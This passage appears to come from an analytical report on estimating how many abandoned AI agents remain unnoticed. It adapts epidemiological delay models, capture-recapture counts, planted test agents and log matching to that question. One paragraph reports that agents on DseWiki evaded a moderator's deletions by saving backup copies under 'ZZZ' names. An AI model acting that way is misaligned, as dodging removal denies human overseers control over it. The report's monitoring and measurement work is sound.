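Multiplying the three shares gives an estimate that people notice 50 percent of abandoned agents in the same quarter, instead of 70. Multiplying only the first two gives 75 percent within one quarter, and the first share alone gives 90 percent within two. The 60 agents in the bottom row are therefore about half of the 120 that people will eventually notice. Dividing each row's count by its percentage in the same way gives 80 for the row above and 60 for the one above that. Adding the 40 in the top row brings the total to 300, so people have yet to notice 86 of these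 agents.

The figure of 86 excludes agents that end silently and any that go unnoticed for more than a year. Seaman and colleagues warn that the data can't show what share of cases have delays longer than the observation period. A model can fit the recorded delays well and still miss a separate group with much longer ones. They suggest that very ill patients kept alive on ventilators for a long time could be such a group. Among agents, the obscure half could be one.

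### A growing number of abandonments

If the number of abandonments has been growing, the steady-state formula gives too high a total, because operators abandoned fewer agents in the past and fewer old cases remain. Suppose the inflow is a per month now and has been growing at a continuous rate g, and agents leave at a rate k. The inflow x months ago was a × e^(−gx), and a share e^(−kx) of those agents are still unnoticed. Adding up over all past months gives

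U = a / (k + g)

If the inflow doubles every year, g is 0.058 per month. There are then about 8,900 unnoticed dormant agents instead of 14,000, and 1,300 quiet ones instead of 1,600. Busy agents leave so quickly that their number hardly changes. The total falls from 15,700 to about 10,300, so the steady-state formula overestimates it by about 50 percent.

The estimate is too low if the inflow figure is out of date. An analyst who used last year's inflow of 1,000 a month without allowing for growth would get 7,850, about a quarter too low. The estimate is also too low when the inflow drops. If the company stopped anyone from creating agents and found owners for all the existing ones, the formula would immediately give zero, although 14,000 abandoned dormant agents would remain, and about 4,200 would remain a year later.

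Growth also shortens the average delay among cases noticed now, as it may have done in Mandiant's data. With the same doubling, dormant agents noticed this month would have waited 6.3 months on average, although the true average is ten months. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends grouping cases by when they began and following them forward, instead of grouping them by when they ended. The analyst then needs to correct only for truncation. The paper advises against correcting for both truncation and growth, because that overestimates the average delay.

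The assumed growth rate can greatly change the estimate. When Seaman and colleagues estimated the growth rate from their COVID-19 data, they got 11 percent a day and an average delay of 19 days. When they instead assumed 14 percent, an estimate from earlier in the epidemic, the average delay was 36 days. Charniga and colleagues note that the method they recommend gave poor estimates in simulations with very rapid growth and long delays, conditions that may also apply to abandoned agents.

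### Searches that share clues

Comparing the lists from two searches gives too low a total if the searchers help each other. The two teams that found 40 and 30 agents, with 12 in common, produced an estimate of 100. Suppose the first team had emailed the second team ten agents that the second team hadn't found. The second list would then have 40 agents, 22 of them shared, and the estimate would be 40 × 40 / 22, or 73. The teams would still have found the same 58 agents between them, but the estimated number still missing would have dropped from 42 to 15.

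Real searchers share clues very quickly. Willison linked to hints of other affected wikis within hours of the first report on DseWiki.

A company can ask each team to finish its list before the teams share results, and to record how it found each agent so that an analyst can exclude agents found through tips. A better check is to hide some harmless test agents and see how many a search finds. If it finds 8 of 20 test agents and 30 real ones, it probably finds about 40 percent of the agents, which implies about 75 real ones. With only 20 test agents, the range is wide, from about 47 to 157. This also assumes that the test agents are as easy to find as the real ones.

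### One decision that ends thousands of agents

According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, OpenAI probably stopped the thousands of agents on DseWiki with a single intervention. A database that listed each agent as a separate case would contain thousands of cases with the same ending, and its average delay would mostly reflect one company's decision.

Avanzi, Tan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with data breaches in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). In 2017 a breach at the travel company Sabre affected many businesses that used its booking system. A widely used public database recorded one breach, while state authorities recorded one for each business that reported it. Avanzi and colleagues prefer the state count because every affected business bears a loss. That approach suits measuring the harm abandoned agents do,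 but for judging how certain a rate is, it makes more sense to count a shutdown as one event.

When agents stop together, the main effect is to make the estimate more uncertain. Suppose operators abandon 100 agents a month, nobody notices any of them, and each has a 5 percent chance per month of stopping independently. About 2,000 will be running at any time, give or take 90. If instead all the agents stop together whenever a provider retires a model, once every 20 months on average, the long-run average is still 2,000. But on any given day there is a one-in-ten chance that fewer than about 210 are running and a one-in-ten chance that more than 4,600 are.

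A year-long study would have a 55 percent chance of seeing no shutdown, in which case it would estimate the silent-end rate at zero. An estimate should therefore include the chance of a mass shutdown as a separate input, based on how often providers have retired models or closed accounts. Providers publish the dates of many of these events, so data for this input are easier to find than data for most of the others.

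### When people start looking

In September 2026 several groups began searching the web for traces of agents, so any notice rate from before then is probably out of date. Suppose a similar effort doubled the notice rate for dormant agents in the worked estimate, from 0.05 to 0.10 per month. Discoveries would rise from 700 a month to 1,400. An analyst who still used the old rate would conclude there were 28,000 unnoticed dormant agents, when the true number was 14,000 and starting to fall. Six months later there would be about 11,200, with about 1,120 discoveries a month.

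Avanzi and colleagues call the share of breaches that companies report the "reporting propensity", and they show that it can change sharply. In their example, Australian notifications rose by 712 percent, to about eight times as many, between the last year of the voluntary scheme and the first year of mandatory reporting. The number of breaches probably did not grow eightfold.

More searching also distorts the correction for recent cases, which assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. In the table of quarters, the 60 agents noticed from the last quarter implied 120 in total because people usually noticed half in the same quarter. If new searches had raised that share to 75 percent, the total would be only 80. Avanzi and colleagues found the opposite change in data breaches, where reporting delays got longer. Longer delays would make the correction underestimate the number of recent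 cases not yet noticed.

A company can track its own effort by running the same search every quarter, with the same tools and hours, and reporting those results separately from what people find by chance. It can also keep a few test agents running at all times. If staff noticed 10 percent of them last quarter and 20 percent this quarter, the company is looking harder, regardless of any change in the number of real cases.

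### Agents that change what they do

The worked estimate assumes that each agent stays in one class. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the dormant agents are restarted each month and become busy. The number of dormant agents falls from 14,000 to about 12,700, and about 127 restarted agents join the 200 newly abandoned busy ones every month. The number of busy agents, which spend money and write to people, rises from 100 to about 164, even though the total number of agents falls by 8 percent.

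Changes in the other direction are less serious. If half of the busy agents cut their spending each month, as the agents in OpenLife could do by waking less often, about 40 a month would become quiet, and the number of quiet agents would rise from 1,600 to 1,760. An administrator can measure these changes by reclassifying every agent each month and counting how many changed class.

An agent may also respond to attempts to remove it. According to Willison's timeline, the agents on DseWiki realised on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began saving backup copies under names beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. If abandoned agents adapted in similar ways, the rate at which people removed them would fall over time, and a rate estimated from the first few weeks would be too high.

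### Tests with planted agents

The most direct test is to leave harmless agents without an operator and record how long people take to notice them. Because the organisers know about every agent, they can include the waiting times of those that nobody notices, which a list of discoveries leaves out. Two US government agencies have run comparable tests, one with invented people and one with staged intruders.

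*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (GAO, 2025) describes how GAO, Congress's audit office, invented 20 people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names. The federal insurance marketplace approved 19 of them for 2025, and GAO dropped the other application after a broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one person's cover because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. The other 18 were still covered in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

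If all 19 people had been covered since January, one cancellation in about 170 person-months of cover would be a rate of 0.6 percent a month. With only one cancellation, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent, and GAO says its results can't be generalised to all enrolments. The cancellation is also closer to a silent end than to being noticed, because it followed from a missing document and GAO doesn't suggest that anyone suspected the person was invented. In an earlier case, the marketplace told an invented applicant that documents had confirmed their income, although GAO had sent none. Records of who is responsible for an agent can also show something as confirmed when it wasn't.

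The other test measured dwell time. In early 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had a team break into the network of a large federal organisation without warning the staff who defend it. A few trusted people there knew about the exercise. After five months the security team did not appear to be investigating, so the intruders told them. System administrators in a different department had been looking into odd network traffic for weeks, but the security team didn't know. Security software had also detected some of the intruders' tools, but nobody checked its alerts every day.

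Like the moderator on DseWiki, the administrators saw traces without recognising what they meant. But this was a single organisation, and the team was imitating skilled attackers who try to hide. An abandoned agent doesn't normally try to hide, so five months probably overstates how long a busy agent would go unnoticed. It could understate the time for a quiet agent that never sets off an alarm.

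#### Designing a test for agents

A company could create a fictitious employee, give her some agents, and then close her account through its usual process for departing staff. This would also test whether anyone takes over the agents. The agents should read only test files, write only to colleagues, and have a small spending limit and an end date that they can't change. Someone outside the IT department should keep the list of test agents and be able to stop them all at once. That person needs to answer quickly when staff ask whether an agent is part of the test, or staff may dismiss a real abandoned agent as a planted one.

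Suppose a company plants 20 agents for six months, and staff notice four of them, after 1, 2, 4 and 5 months. Those four waited 12 months in total and the other 16 waited 96, so the notice rate is 4 per 108 agent-months, or 3.7 percent a month. That makes the average wait about 27 months, though with only four discoveries it could be anywhere from about 10 to 99. Averaging only the four noticed delays would give three months. If staff had noticed none of the 20, the rate would probably be below 3/120, or 2.5 percent a month, and the average wait at least 40 months.

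About 20 discoveries in each class would put the rate within roughly 40 percent below and 55 percent above the true figure. With the notice rates from the worked estimate and no silent ends, that would require these numbers:

| Class | Notice rate per month | Length of test | Share noticed by the end | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 0.05 | 12 months | 45% | 45 |
| Quiet | 0.10 | 12 months | 70% | 29 |
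| Busy | 1.8 | 2 months | 97% | 21 |

A test of this size takes few resources because most of the agents do almost nothing, but one discovery can lead to others. An administrator who finds an agent belonging to the fictitious employee will probably look for the rest, and may find them all the same day. Using several fictitious employees in different departments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The test may also change the organisation. After CISA's exercise, the organisation involved removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts (accounts that programs use), which it had decided were unnecessary. A second test there would probably give a different result.

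Planted agents can't show how quickly suppliers or strangers would notice an abandoned agent unless those people have agreed to take part, and people who have agreed may be watching for one.

### Matching provider logs with owner records

A model provider knows when each access key last made a request, and a company knows who owned the key and when that person left. Matching these records would show how long each agent kept running after its owner left. It would also reveal silent ends, where an agent's requests stop without anyone blocking it.

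GAO ran a similar check when it compared 2023 insurance enrolments with official death records. More than 58,000 social security numbers appeared in both. Of the about 26,000 cases GAO looked at more closely, over 7,000 also matched on name or birth date, and the person had died before the enrolment began. In over 19,000, the names and birth dates were different, which may point to made-up identities. Matching agents to former staff by account number alone would probably also mix real cases with errors, so someone would have to check a sample by hand.

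The marketplace does its own check against death records twice a year, but it ends coverage automatically only for people who are enrolled alone. A rule that flags an agent only when every listed owner has left could have a similar gap, because it would miss an agent whose remaining owner is a software account.

If a company matched its records every six months and each match caught 60 percent of the abandoned agents, the average wait would be seven months. If its logs went back only 90 days, it would also miss any agent that stopped soon after the previous check.

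Matching works only where someone keeps a record of owners, so it would not cover a hobbyist's abandoned agent. Several agents may also share one key, so a colleague's daily use of that key could hide an abandoned agent.

### Publishing both dates

Reports of incidents involving agents could give both the date of the act and the date when someone recognised it. Public records of data breaches often lack these dates. Avanzi and colleagues found 17 US states that publish the breaches companies report to them, but only eight clearly give the date of the breach, and only Maine gives the date of discovery. The researchers therefore had to study the total delay from breach to report, and could not separate the time a company took to find a breach from the time it took to report it.

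The date someone notices an agent can be very different from the date the discovery is published. According to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*, OpenAI reportedly kept quiet about DseWiki for weeks while it dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. A database that records only the publication date would count those weeks as time when nobody had noticed.

A useful record would also include who recognised the agent and how, whether it still had an operator, and whether the same decision shut down other agents. All the records would need the same threshold for inclusion. Indiana requires companies to report every breach that affects its residents, and 7 percent of the breaches it publishes affect more than 500 of them. Washington requires reports only for breaches that affect more than 500 residents, and 90 percent of the breaches it publishes are above that number. Comparing the two lists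 without knowing the rules would make Washington's breaches seem far larger.
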